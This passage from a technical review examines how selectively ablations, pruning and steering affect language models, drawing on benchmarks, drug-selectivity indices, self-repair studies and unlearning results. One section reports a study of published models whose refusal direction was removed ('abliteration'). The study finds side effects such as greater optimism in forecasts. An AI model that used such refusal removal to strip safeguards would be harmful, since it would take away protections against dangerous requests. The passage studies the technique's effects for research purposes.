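If the ablation raises the biased probe's accuracy from 70% to 85% and an unbiased probe reaches 95%, the score is 15/25, or 0.6. A small denominator can make this score unstable too. If the biased probe starts at 93%, each percentage point of accuracy after the ablation changes the score by 0.5.

*Targeted probe perturbation* uses one probe for each of several classes, such as professions. The researchers zero the latents most important for one class and calculate

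average accuracy lost by the targeted probe − average accuracy lost by the other probes.

Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the sign reversed, although their description makes the intended meaning clear. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives the formula with the correct sign. Because the score is a difference, a more damaging ablation can outscore a more selective one. An ablation that lowers the target by 40 points and the others by 20 scores 20, while one that lowers the target by 18 points and leaves the others unchanged scores 18.

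Both probe tests use stored activations without running the rest of the network, so they don't measure how later layers use the latents or what the language model does. An ablation may make a probe for nurses fail without affecting the model's writing about nurses, or it may change that writing while the probe still works.

The remaining test, RAVEL, does run the model. It checks whether changing a few latents can make the model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. The final score averages one measure of changing the intended fact and another of preserving the rest. An intervention with no effect would score about 0.5, because it would fail the first measure and pass the second.

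### An audit of the probe tests

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested several of these scores on artificial activations whose true features were known. Chanin, who co-wrote SAEBench, generated the activations from 16,384 features and trained 35 SAEs on them, each with 4,096 latents. Chanin also built an oracle whose latents had the exact directions and coefficients of the 4,096 most frequent features. A good score should rank the oracle at or near the top.

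With ten latents ablated, the standard setting, the oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on spurious correlation removal. The trained SAEs' scores still tended to rise with their true quality, with a rank correlation of 0.65. With 500 latents ablated, the correlation was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. On targeted probe perturbation with ten latents ablated, scores had almost no correlation with true quality (−0.03).

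Removing a fixed number of latents could explain the results for spurious correlation removal. The oracle represents each feature with a single latent, so removing ten latents to erase one feature also removes nine unrelated latents. In a worse SAE, all ten latents may carry part of the feature. A fixed number therefore causes more unrelated latents to be removed from dictionaries that concentrate the feature in fewer latents.

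The scores are also noisy. Chanin ran each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. For targeted probe perturbation with ten latents, the mean score was 0.025 and the standard deviation was 39% of the mean. By Chanin's formula, the scores of two SAEs tested once each would need to differ by about 0.039 before anyone could conclude that one was better.

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using either probe test to evaluate SAEs. Both scores fell to about zero when Chanin shuffled the directions of a real SAE's latents, so the tests can be used to distinguish a working dictionary from a broken one, but not to reliably rank two working ones. The artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. In variants of that data, the correlation for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Chanin did not audit the unlearning score.

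### One example, seven scores

Researchers can apply the drug indices to ablations by replacing a drug's binding strength for each protein with the loss that removing a unit adds to each behaviour. Suppose they test two units on a target behaviour and ten others. Removing unit A adds 0.50 nats to the target and 0.05 to each of the others. Removing unit B adds 0.50 to the target, 0.50 to one other behaviour and nothing to the other nine.

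| Score | Unit A | Unit B | More selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target loss divided by mean other loss | 10 | 10 | Tie |
| Partition index (target's share of all loss) | 0.5 | 0.5 | Tie |
| Entropy of the shares | 1.84 | 0.69 | B |
| Gini coefficient | 0.41 | 0.82 | B |
| Share of others losing over 0.01 nats | 1 | 0.1 | B |
| Share of others losing over 0.1 nats | 0 | 0.1 | A |
| Largest other loss | 0.05 | 0.50 | A |

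Uitdehaag and Zaman argued for entropy using two imaginary drugs, one with eleven targets and one with two. The shares of loss match the shares of binding for these drugs. Uitdehaag and Zaman call the drug with two targets intuitively more specific, and it also scores as more specific by entropy.

For an edited network, the intuition is much weaker. Removing unit A makes the model slightly worse at ten things, which users might never notice. Removing unit B damages one other ability as much as the behaviour the developer wanted to stop. Removing B may still be the better choice if that ability is writing limericks, but removing A is clearly better if it is refusing to help with a poisoning.

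The scores disagree because they add up harm differently. The mean is the same for ten losses of 0.05 as for one loss of 0.50, which is reasonable if harm is proportional to loss and all behaviours matter equally. If small losses are tolerable but large ones make a model useless for some purpose, the largest loss is a better guide, and so is the sum of squared losses, which is 0.025 for A and 0.25 for B. If every damaged behaviour creates a fixed amount of work, such as a round of repairs and retesting, the number of damaged behaviours matters more and B is preferable.

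A developer who knows how much each behaviour matters can multiply each loss by a weight and add up the results, which makes the judgement explicit. Entropy is a poor substitute because, as with drugs, it ignores which behaviour is the target. A unit whose removal adds 0.01 nats to the target's loss and 0.99 to one bystander's has an entropy of 0.06, so it scores as far more selective than A or B even though almost all the damage is off-target.

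### Unequal scales

Adding up or averaging losses also assumes that the tests measure them on the same scale. Accuracy often doesn't meet this requirement because it cannot fall below zero and may hide changes near its maximum. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) demonstrates the problem in GPT-2 small. Huang selected the five attention heads whose removal most damaged performance on a word-copying task, and used simple addition as the off-target task. The intact model got no additions right, so accuracy could not have shown any damage to addition. Yet removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by an average of about 0.27 nats, roughly two-thirds of the 0.41 nats lost on copying.

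Loss in nats is also hard to compare across tasks. A loss summed over a long answer will usually be larger than one summed over a short answer, and a change of 0.05 nats may matter more on a task the model performs almost perfectly. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) puts results on a common scale by reporting the fraction of the model's original general performance that remains, counting only performance above chance on multiple-choice tests. On a test with four options, where chance is 25%, a fall from 85% to 70% leaves 45 of the original 60 points above chance, or 75%.

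Li and Subramani score each task using only accuracy on that task, so differences in difficulty between tasks cannot distort the result. For task A, they take the accuracy lost when they remove the components most important for A, and subtract the average accuracy lost on A when they remove the components chosen for each other task. But the score for A doesn't measure how removing A's components affects the other tasks, which is mainly what a developer who plans to remove them needs to know.

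### Selection and random controls

Even with an accurate score, researchers will overestimate a unit's selectivity if they use the same examples to choose the unit and to score it. Suppose that removing any one of 1,000 units raises the loss by exactly 0.50 nats on the target set and 0.05 on the retain set, and that each measurement of the retain increase has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The lowest of the 1,000 measurements will typically be about 0.018, so the unit with that measurement will appear to have a target-to-retain ratio of about 28, although every unit's true ratio is 10.

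Scoring the chosen units on new examples corrects for this. Huang split 200 copying examples in half, using one half to select heads and the other to test them, and the ranking of all 144 heads was almost the same in both. But new examples correct only for luck. If the retain set contains no medical text, new examples from the same source will also lack it, and a unit chosen for its low retain loss may be important for medicine. It is therefore worth keeping some entire behaviours out of the selection.

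Another basic check is to remove something else of the same size and compare the damage. Removing the five heads that Huang selected reduced performance on new copying examples by an average of 0.412 nats, compared with 0.029 for random heads, and none of 1,000 random selections matched them. This showed that the heads mattered for copying, but not that the damage was selective. Copying suffered more than addition by 0.139 nats, and random selections produced at least as large a difference about 8% of the time. When Huang repeated the experiment with 500 examples, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and random selections matched it about 27% of the time. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the selected heads did pass this selectivity test.

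A few random removals are not enough to judge whether an ablation is selective. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compares removing the neurons linked to each of 16 concepts with removing random sets of the same size. The spread of losses from random removals kept growing as the number of sets increased, because a few sets contained neurons on which the network depended heavily. With 320 random sets, removing the linked neurons did more damage than removing any random set for eight of the 16 concepts in the fully trained model.

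The random set should also match the *amount* of activity removed. Siam and colleagues did not include this control in their experiments on pruned Qwen2.5 models. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) makes this kind of comparison, measuring how much of an ablation's effect any disturbance of the same size in the same place would produce.

Ablating a random unit as a control helps to explain collateral loss. If ablating the chosen unit and ablating a random unit both raise the loss on medical questions by 0.05 nats, the increase probably comes from general disruption. Patients who rely on the model's answers are exposed to the same increase whatever its cause, so researchers should not simply subtract the random unit's result from the collateral loss.

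Huang also found that a common shortcut in code for ablating a head removes the wrong thing. It zeroes a slice of the attention block's output, where the contributions of all the heads have already mixed. The shortcut's results had a correlation of only 0.057 with those of the correct method, and the two methods had none of their top five heads in common. A selectivity score calculated with the shortcut would measure the effect of removing that mixed slice instead of the intended head.

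### What to report

The most useful report is a full table of effects that lists every behaviour tested, its original level and how much it changed, including improvements. Karvonen and colleagues decline to combine their own measures into one score because the choice of weights would be arbitrary. A full table lets readers apply their own weights, which they can't do with an average because it hides the individual effects.

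Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) produced such tables for three language models in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, although they added directions instead of removing them. They steered each model towards about 50 behaviours, one at a time, and had another language model rate 67 behaviours in the resulting text on a four-point scale. Between 33% and 50% of the effects on other behaviours were statistically significant. Some behaviours increased and others decreased, so much of the change would have cancelled out in a simple average.

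The table should record whether each behaviour increased or decreased. Whether the change is an improvement needs a separate judgement, because the same change can be good in some cases and bad in others. For example, if removing a unit makes a model refuse more requests, that may be welcome for requests about weapons but harmful for requests about first aid.

Researchers can compare two units fairly only when ablating them has the same effect on the target. *Where, What, and How to Forget* (2026) reports that several methods of removing hazardous knowledge reduced general performance by about the same amount when applied weakly, but that the differences grew with stronger forgetting. A comparison at one arbitrary strength could therefore miss the difference.

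*Mechanism-Guided Selective Unlearning for RLVR-Induced Reasoning* (2026) gives a clearer example, though it involves retraining a model to forget certain mathematics problems instead of ablating it. One method lowered the score on a general mathematics test only from 188 correct answers out of 256 to 187, but the model still solved 44 of the problems it was supposed to forget, down from 45. A harsher method reduced the number of those problems solved to 22 and the general score to 172. When the researchers raised the harsher method's learning rate by 40%, the general score fell to 13. If only the harm were reported, the first method would look best even though it barely worked.

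Evaluators should measure the whole *dose curve*, from a slight weakening of the unit to its full removal, and report the other losses at the dose where the target loss reaches the required level. If no dose reaches that level, they should report that too. *Forget What Comes Next* summarizes each curve by the area under it, which is 1 for a method that forgets everything required without other losses and 0 for one that forgets nothing. The area takes every dose into account, but that includes weak doses no developer would choose.

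A safety margin is easier to interpret. Suppose that removing 40% of a unit's contribution raises the target behaviour's loss by the required 0.50 nats, and that no other behaviour's loss rises by more than an agreed limit of 0.05 nats until the dose reaches 80%. The margin is 80/40, or 2. If no other behaviour crosses the limit at full removal, the margin is above 2.5. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) makes a related argument about steering: a ratio of responses at one dose depends on which dose the researcher picks, while the midpoint of a fitted curve describes the curve as a whole. The report should still include the curves, because curves with very different slopes can have the same margin.

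The report should also name the behaviour that suffers most. Chance tends to inflate that behaviour's measured loss too. If ten behaviours each truly lose 0.05 nats and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.02 nats, the largest measured loss will average about 0.08 nats. Measuring that behaviour's loss again on new examples gives an estimate without this bias.

Every figure needs a confidence interval, especially those that seem to show no harm. If an edited model makes no new errors on 200 questions, the true rate of new errors could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. Ong and colleagues report that their design could not detect changes smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points. A statistically insignificant result in their table therefore means that any effect was probably small, but does not rule one out.

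### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

The partition index and the entropy have a physical meaning for drugs that they lack for networks. A drug molecule that binds one protein is unavailable to the others, but removing a unit does not divide a fixed amount of damage among behaviours. More damage to one behaviour need not mean less damage to another. The shares in the example of units A and B therefore only express the relative sizes of the damage.

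A more serious difference is that behaviours, unlike proteins, cannot be counted. Biologists can list the human kinases and say what fraction of them a panel covers. Nobody has a list of everything a language model can do, and how to divide its abilities is largely a matter of choice. Suppose the one behaviour damaged by removing unit B was translation, and another researcher tests translation as ten separate languages, with the same loss in each. Both units would then be scored on 19 other behaviours instead of ten.

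| Score | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Target loss divided by mean other loss | 10 | 1.9 |
| Partition index | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Entropy | 2.57 | 2.40 |
| Largest other loss | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The units are the same, but A now does better on the two scores that were tied, and B's lead in entropy has almost disappeared. Of the scores, only the largest loss is unchanged. Any average over behaviours depends on how the researcher chose to divide those behaviours.

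A great advantage of studying networks rather than patients is that researchers can copy them. They can give the original and edited models exactly the same inputs, so differences between people or prompts do not confuse the comparison. They can also try an edit strong enough to ruin the model, discard the damaged copy and start again. Huang's main experiment took 199 seconds on an ordinary computer without a graphics processor, and a repeat run gave exactly the same results. Ong and colleagues generated about 128,000 texts per model for their tables.

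Copying the model also lets researchers look for damage that nobody thought to list. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) argue that fixed benchmarks are badly suited to this search. They give the original and edited models the same prompts and ask a language model to describe how the answers differ. Another language model then uses the description to judge which of the two models wrote answers to new prompts. They reject descriptions that do not help with this task, correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

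Pope and colleagues tested the method by secretly instructing one copy of a model to adopt a persona, using 36 personas in separate runs. The method found the persona in every run, using only prompts on other subjects. On average, 65% of the groups of prompts revealed it. But a persona affects answers on many subjects, so it is easier to find than most collateral loss. If an ablation removed only the model's knowledge of constellations, the method could not detect the loss unless some prompts were about stars.

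## How do the replacement value and the network's compensation change the result?

Researchers who remove the same unit and score the same behaviours can still get different results. An ablation must replace the original activation with another value, which has effects of its own. Later parts of the network also respond to the change and often partly offset it.

### A neuron that does not rest at zero

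Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on French text and 4 on all other text, and one input in ten is French. The French signal is the difference of 2. The neuron's resting value of 4 was present throughout training, and later layers may depend on it. The table shows how far each replacement moves the activation.

| Replacement | New value | Change on French text | Change on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
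| Zero | 0 | −6 | −4 |
| Mean over all text | 4.2 | −1.8 | +0.2 |
| Mean over French text | 6 | 0 | +2 |
| Value from a random input | 4 or 6 | −2 in 90% of cases | +2 in 10% of cases |
| Resting value | 4 | −2 | 0 |

Replacing the neuron's activation with any constant deletes the information, because the neuron no longer distinguishes French from other text, but the side effects depend greatly on the constant. Zeroing the neuron shifts its activation on all other text by twice the size of the French signal. If the model's English then got worse, a developer might wrongly conclude that the neuron carried information about English. Using the mean over French text instead leaves French inputs unchanged and makes all other text look French. Averaging over the forget set can therefore preserve the behaviour it was meant to remove while damaging other behaviour.

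Resampling changes the activation by the same average amounts as replacing it with its mean over all text, but on other text it makes a few large changes instead of many small ones. If later layers tolerate small changes better than large ones, resampling will do more damage.

Many ReLU neurons are inactive on most inputs, so their usual output is zero. This may be why zeroing units did less damage than replacing them with their mean activations in the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Morcos and colleagues tested.

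### Missing information and false signals

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two sources of loss. *Deletion* removes information about the input. *Spoofing* adds false information, which makes the network process the input as if it were a different one or gives later layers unfamiliar activations.

To minimize spoofing, *optimal ablation* replaces the activation with the constant that gives the smallest average loss. It starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent. In theory, no replacement that ignores the input can do better. If a method draws its replacement at random, its expected loss is the average of the losses from the constants it might draw, and at least one of those constants must do as well as the average. Any extra loss from another method that ignores the input therefore comes from spoofing.

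Li and Janson compared the methods in GPT-2 small, using sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just before naming the person Mary gave something to. The model should continue with "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, the loss under optimal ablation was 33% of that under mean ablation, 18% of that under resampling and 11% of that under zero ablation. By their argument, nearly nine-tenths of the loss from zeroing a typical component came from inserting the value zero rather than from removing the component.

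Optimal ablation measures how important a component is, so a developer who wants to stop a behaviour would have to adapt it. Optimising the constant on French text would give 6 in the example, which leaves French unaffected. Optimising it on a retain set of other text would give 4, which removes the signal and disturbs nothing else. The best value depends on what the retain set contains.

### Comparisons across models

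A simpler option is *peak ablation*, which replaces a neuron's activation with its most common value. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024) tested it on three language models and an image classifier, ViT, by removing random neurons from the attention heads. The table gives each model's accuracy, in per cent, with half of its attention-head neurons removed.

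| Replacement | OPT-1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 55.1 | 60.1 | 73.0 | 80.3 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 | 51.1 | 48.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| Resampled | 26.0–29.9 | 17.9–27.0 | 16.1–24.8 | 39.3 |

The three constants gave similar results because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. An average over thousands of neurons gives little information about the minority centred elsewhere, for which the choice of constant matters most. Resampling did especially badly, but Pochinkov and colleagues took the replacement values from random characters, random tokens, machine-generated text or random pixels. Values from ordinary inputs might have done less harm. No constant was best in every case. With 90% of the neurons removed from RoBERTa, zero gave an accuracy of 11.2%,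 compared with 6.4% for the most common value.

The replacement value can also change how selective a unit appears. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation, including a version in which they removed individual neurons instead of whole heads and MLP blocks. For one method of choosing neurons, zero-ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by an average of 29.4 percentage points more than zero-ablating another task's neurons did. With mean ablation, the gap was 36.1 points. The gap rose from 19.9 to 32.2 points in Llama-3.2-3B but barely changed in Qwen3-4B.

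The neurons were selective under both zero ablation and mean ablation, but zero ablation understated their selectivity in some models. The advantage of mean ablation may be smaller in practice, because Li and Subramani calculated the means from the task they were testing, separately for each position in the prompt. A deployed edit usually has to use the same replacement value for every task.

### Self-repair

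In *self-repair*, later components offset part of an ablation's effect. Researchers noticed this while studying how GPT-2 small completes the sentences about Mary and John. When they ablated the heads that copy the correct name to the output, other heads, which they called *backup* heads, contributed more to the answer.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers when a language model recalled facts (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023). More important components were more likely to be robust to ablation, so a small drop in performance after ablating a component is weak evidence that it did little.

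Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, examined individual attention heads on general text. They found self-repair in many later layers of several models, but it was incomplete and noisy, and its size varied between heads. They attributed part of the self-repair to the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks the stream, this step amplifies everything that remains. Another part came from a small set of *erasure neurons*, which normally cancel some of the output of earlier components and have less to cancel once that output is gone.

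### Placing ablations on a dose scale

Erasure neurons suggest that compensation can be a by-product of something the network was already doing. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this more generally in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They had instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B judge whether statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact it asserted. The *verdict margin* was the model's average score for forms of the correct word, "true" or "false", minus its average score for forms of the wrong one.

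In each model, the verdict depended heavily on one or two neurons, the *core*. Replacing their activations with those from the partner statement cut the margin by 53% to 57%.

The dose scale measures how much of the core's signal an intervention leaves. If a neuron's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, and m is the midpoint between them, then replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

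λ = 2(v − m) / (a − a′).

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between its original value and its partner's activation, which removes the signal that separates true from false. A dose of −1 sets it to its partner's activation, which inverts the signal.

The French neuron has a midpoint of 5, so setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 on French text and +5 on other text. Replacing it with its mean over all text gives doses of −0.8 and +0.8. Replacing it with 5 would give a dose of 0 on both, but it would also move the neuron by 1 on all other text, while the resting value of 4 would not move it there. The replacement that gives a dose of 0 is therefore a good reference point for studying the signal, though it may not cause the least collateral loss.

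With the standard methods, the dose depends on the data. Mean ablation gave an average dose of 0 when the reference set had equal numbers of true and false statements, but pairs with a small difference in activation received large doses, with magnitudes up to 5.1. Resampling a neuron's activation from another statement in the same task tends to give a dose near +1, which leaves the neuron's signal almost intact, if the two statements have the same truth value, and a dose near −1, which reverses the signal, if they don't.

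### How later directions respond

Ahmad and colleagues set the core to several doses and measured the effect of 81 later directions, most of them single neurons. They chose directions that raise or lower the scores of words related to truth or falsity. To measure a direction's contribution, they gave it the activation it would have on the partner statement, with the core altered in a matching way, and recorded how much the margin fell. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution roughly followed a straight line:

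contribution = own + γλ.

Here *own* is the direction's contribution when the core's signal is gone, and the slope γ measures how that contribution changes with the signal. For one neuron in Mistral, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The neuron lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 at a dose of 0, and by almost nothing at −1. The same line describes its behaviour throughout, but someone who compared the model only before and after an ablation might conclude that the neuron had reacted to the damage.

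Of the 81 directions, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Sixteen of those had positive slopes, so they passed on the core's signal. The other 52 had negative slopes, and Ahmad and colleagues call them *counterweights* because they work against the core's signal even before an ablation. When the signal weakens, they oppose it less, which looks like repair. Some counterweights still support the correct verdict overall in the intact model. One in Mistral contributes 0.30 independently of the core and −0.08 in response to it, for a total of 0.22.

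The count of 68 comes from a test of whether each slope was zero, which does not measure whether the response was straight. A separate test fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the results at +½ and −½. The predictions were typically within 9% of each direction's range. A quadratic curve through the same three doses had about a sixth of the squared error. The straight line is still a useful approximation within this range. Beyond −1 the responses level off, so the line does not apply to an ablation such as zeroing the French neuron.

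Compensation varied widely between models. With the core's signal inverted, a single counterweight neuron in Gemma supplied about 30% of the remaining margin on true statements, while the equivalent neuron in Llama supplied less than 2%. Changes in the final normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the shifts that Ahmad and colleagues checked in three of the models.

They also tested GPT-2 small on the task with Mary and John. Seven of the ten later heads that the core could influence followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had classed five of them as backup heads, so much of the apparent backup in this circuit was a response that already existed before the ablation.

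The evidence covers one true-or-false task in four models and one circuit in GPT-2. The ratio of 52 to 16 reflects how Ahmad and colleagues chose the directions and may differ for other directions. Their results also do not rule out components that become active only after an ablation. They measured only the target behaviour in each case, so the effect of compensation on unrelated behaviour remains unknown.

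### Comparing removals at equal doses

If one researcher zeroes a neuron and another replaces a different neuron with its mean, the difference in collateral loss may reflect the replacement more than the neuron. A fair comparison therefore needs the same replacement rule and the same effect on the target. It should also report how far each replacement moves the neuron's activation on other inputs, relative to the size of the target signal. For the French neuron, zeroing moves the activation on other inputs by twice the size of the target signal, while using the resting value doesn't move it.

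The replacement value also matters for partial removals. Moving the French neuron halfway to zero gives 3 on French text and 2 on other text, while moving it halfway to its resting value gives 5 and 4. Both halve the French signal, but the first shifts the neuron by 2 on other text and the second leaves it unchanged there, so the neuron's safety margin could depend on which replacement value is used.

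Self-repair matters when researchers want to know what the unit originally did, or whether the loss will stay small after further changes to the model. They don't need to correct for it when measuring what users will experience, because the edited model will compensate in the same way when people use it.

### Removing several units

The losses from separate removals may not add up to the loss from removing the units together. The difference is the *interaction*:

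interaction = loss from removing both − loss from removing A − loss from removing B.

If components A and B can each compensate for the other's removal, removing either one alone might increase the loss by 0.02 nats, while removing both increases it by 0.50. The interaction is the joint increase minus the two separate increases, which here is 0.46 nats. It is negative when both removals damage the same ability and the second has little left to damage.

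Ahmad and colleagues found that combined effects were sometimes larger and sometimes smaller than the sum of the separate effects. They measured compensation, not collateral loss, by recording how far later directions that had opposed the verdict moved towards supporting it. In Gemma, inverting the two core neurons separately produced average shifts of 0.34 and 0.13. Inverting them together produced 0.43, slightly less than the sum of 0.47. In Mistral, the combined shift exceeded the sum at the same dose but fell below it at the strongest dose.

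In GPT-2, one head followed the straight line only when the researchers altered the strongest counterweight together with the core. The head's slope then nearly quadrupled, because the counterweight had been masking most of the head's response. Removing one component at a time would not have revealed this.

Testing every combination is impractical, since even 100 units make 4,950 pairs. It takes less computation to test the exact set that the developer plans to remove, then restore the units one at a time to see which account for the loss.

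### Measuring again after training

Further training can change how much a network compensates. Ahmad and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned models with the pretrained models they were made from. The same directions compensated in both, but the main ones restored a smaller share of the lost margin after tuning.

| Model | Share restored before tuning | Share restored after tuning |
|---|---|---|
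| Gemma-2-9B | 11–13% | 6–9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22–27% | 9–10% |
| Mistral-7B | 24–25% | 8–11% |

Measurements from a pretrained model could therefore understate the effect of the same ablation after tuning, so a developer should repeat them on the final version. The comparison does not show what happens when a developer removes a unit and then trains the model. That training could strengthen the compensation or cause the remaining units to restore the removed behaviour.

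## What have broad tests of edited models found?

Researchers usually test an edited model on the target behaviour and a few others they expect the edit to affect. Tests of less closely related behaviours have found changes that these checks miss, such as a shift towards optimism in models edited to stop them refusing requests. Some of the evidence comes from steering, which is a weaker guide to the effects of removal.

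### Losses on rare and unusual images

*Pruning* sets a share of a network's weights to zero to make the network smaller and faster. It isn't aimed at any particular behaviour, so every change in behaviour is off-target. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) looked for changes that average accuracy doesn't show. At each level of pruning, they trained 30 ImageNet classifiers, zeroing small weights during training, and compared them with 30 unpruned ones.

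Pruning 90% of the weights lowered average accuracy only from 76.7% to 72.6%, but accuracy on 637 of the 1,000 classes changed by significantly more or less than the average. At the 5% significance level, chance would produce about 50 such classes. With half the weights pruned, average accuracy fell by 0.8 percentage points, and 170 classes still differed significantly from the average change. The classes that did worse than average moved further from it than the classes that did better, so the losses were more concentrated than the gains.

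Hooker and colleagues also made a second comparison that didn't require correct labels. They flagged a test image if the most common prediction among the pruned classifiers differed from the most common prediction among the unpruned ones. At 90% pruning, they flagged 5,136 images, about a tenth of the test set. Pruning probably didn't cause all of these disagreements. When they rounded the weights to 16 bits without pruning, accuracy barely changed, but they still flagged 2,019 images. Since they trained each group of classifiers separately, chance differences between training runs may explain most of that number.

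The flagged images were already hard for unpruned classifiers, which got only 40% of them right, compared with 77% of all images. In a study with 85 participants, 44% of the flagged images required a fine distinction, such as between a rock crab and a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. A fifth of the flagged images had a wrong or inadequate label, so a changed prediction was not always worse. Hooker and colleagues conclude that networks use much of their capacity for rare and atypical examples.

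The pruned classifiers were also less robust. At 90% pruning, they lost about 5% of their original accuracy on ordinary photographs but 40% on photographs with one kind of speckled noise. These networks could adapt to the loss of weights during training. A finished model cannot adapt when a unit is removed, so these results may understate how unevenly an ablation can do damage.

### Removing a refusal direction

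Many chatbots have a *refusal direction*, a direction in activation space that strongly influences whether they decline a request. Some developers publish copies of open models with this direction removed and present the change as affecting only refusals. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, tested this claim on a task that gives a model no reason to refuse.

In Fafuła's test, the model plays the research director of an investment fund. It reads analysts' briefs and a debate about a company on the Warsaw Stock Exchange, then predicts whether the share price will rise or fall. It also chooses a time horizon, rates its confidence from 0 to 1 and writes a short "confession" of the case against its own decision. The test covered 60 companies and 18 weeks, with five runs for each combination, for 5,400 decisions per model. The four models were Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3-30B and an edited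 copy of each. Neither original model ever refused.

The task suits this purpose because weekly share prices are hard to predict. None of the models showed any skill at predicting them, so a consistent difference between an original and its edited copy reflects a difference in inclination. The table gives the change from original to edited model, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Measure | Gemma | Qwen |
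|---|---|---|
| Predictions of a rise, percentage points | +12.2 (8.5 to 16.0) | +7.4 (5.0 to 9.7) |
| Average stated confidence | −0.008 (−0.010 to −0.006) | +0.109 (0.097 to 0.120) |
| Uncertainty words per 100 words of confession | −0.95 (−1.11 to −0.80) | −2.17 (−2.25 to −2.09) |
| Concessions such as "although", per 100 words | +1.39 (1.31 to 1.48) | +1.00 (0.88 to 1.12) |
| Decisions with a one-week horizon, percentage points | −0.24 (−0.54 to −0.02) | −42.0 (−46.5 to −37.5) |

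A rising market cannot explain the extra optimism, because both versions of each model were given the same evidence. In weeks when the market fell, the gap was still 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen.

Confidence fell in the Gemma family and rose in the Qwen family. Gemma's average confidence hardly changed, but the share of its decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or less rose from 16% to 30%. Repeated runs agreed with one another about as often as before, so Gemma's lower confidence did not make it less decisive. Whether the edited models expressed less doubt in words depends on what counts as doubt. If concessions count as well as uncertainty words, the total rose for Gemma and fell for Qwen.

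Ordinary checks of ability would have missed most of these changes. All four models always answered in the required format, and Qwen's results on the other instruction-following checks were the same before and after the edit. The changes are off-target effects, but whether they are harmful depends on how the model is used. Edited Gemma made more money than the original in rising weeks and lost more in falling ones, so someone who traded on its advice would have unknowingly taken a larger risk.

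The task involved no refusals, so the edit clearly affected something other than refusal. It is less clear that the refusal direction itself represents caution about shares. Fafuła did not compare the edit with the removal of a random direction, and the developer who made both edited copies has not fully published the procedure. The experiment also used only one task, one language (Polish) and one role. The models may have become more positive or agreeable in general, which a test unrelated to finance could check.

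### Failed predictions and contaminated comparisons

Before collecting the main data, Fafuła registered three predictions, that the edited models would predict more rises, state low confidence less often and express less doubt in their confessions. Only the first passed as registered. The second defined low confidence as 0.45 or below, but at most 0.2% of any model's decisions were that low. Fafuła chose the 0.60 cut-off after seeing the data, and by that measure the edited Gemma stated low confidence more often. For the third, the plan required fixing a list of doubt words before the run, but Fafuła wrote the list afterwards and so treats the result as exploratory.

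The evidence for increased optimism is thus stronger than the evidence for the other changes. It also came from a test planned in two stages: 20 large companies first, then 40 medium-sized ones only if the first stage found an effect. Gemma's predictions of a rise went up by 14.3 points in the first stage and 11.1 in the second, and Qwen's by 5.7 and 8.2.

Two earlier comparisons had gone wrong for reasons unrelated to the removed direction. In one, a pilot, the original and edited models had been through different quantisation software, which stores weights and activations at lower precision. The edited model stated low confidence less often, which suggested that removing the refusal direction also removed doubt. When Fafuła compared models at their published precision, edited Gemma stated low confidence more often.

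The second fault was in the *chat template*, the file that turns messages into the text a model receives. The edited copy of Gemma came with an outdated template that wrapped the instructions in stray brackets and garbled the line breaks, so the two versions received different prompts. Fafuła discovered this by checking the files and the length of each processed prompt. He then discarded the whole run and repeated it with the original template.

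Drug researchers guard against such errors by giving some cells only the inactive solvent. A network equivalent would be a *sham edit*, a copy of the original model that goes through the same conversion, storage and software as the edited one but keeps the unit. Any difference between the original and the sham comes from the tools, so comparing the sham with the edited model isolates the effect of the removal. Someone who downloads an edited model usually cannot make a sham, but can still compare its files with the original's and check the exact text that each model receives.

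### Removing skills from a robot

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, removed skills from robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Their main policy could perform ten tasks in a simulator, such as opening a drawer or putting a bowl on the stove. For each task, they trained a separate expert from the same starting weights and calculated how its weights changed. They then tried to remove the task by subtracting this change from the weights of the ten-task policy. This removes a direction from the weights instead of the activations.

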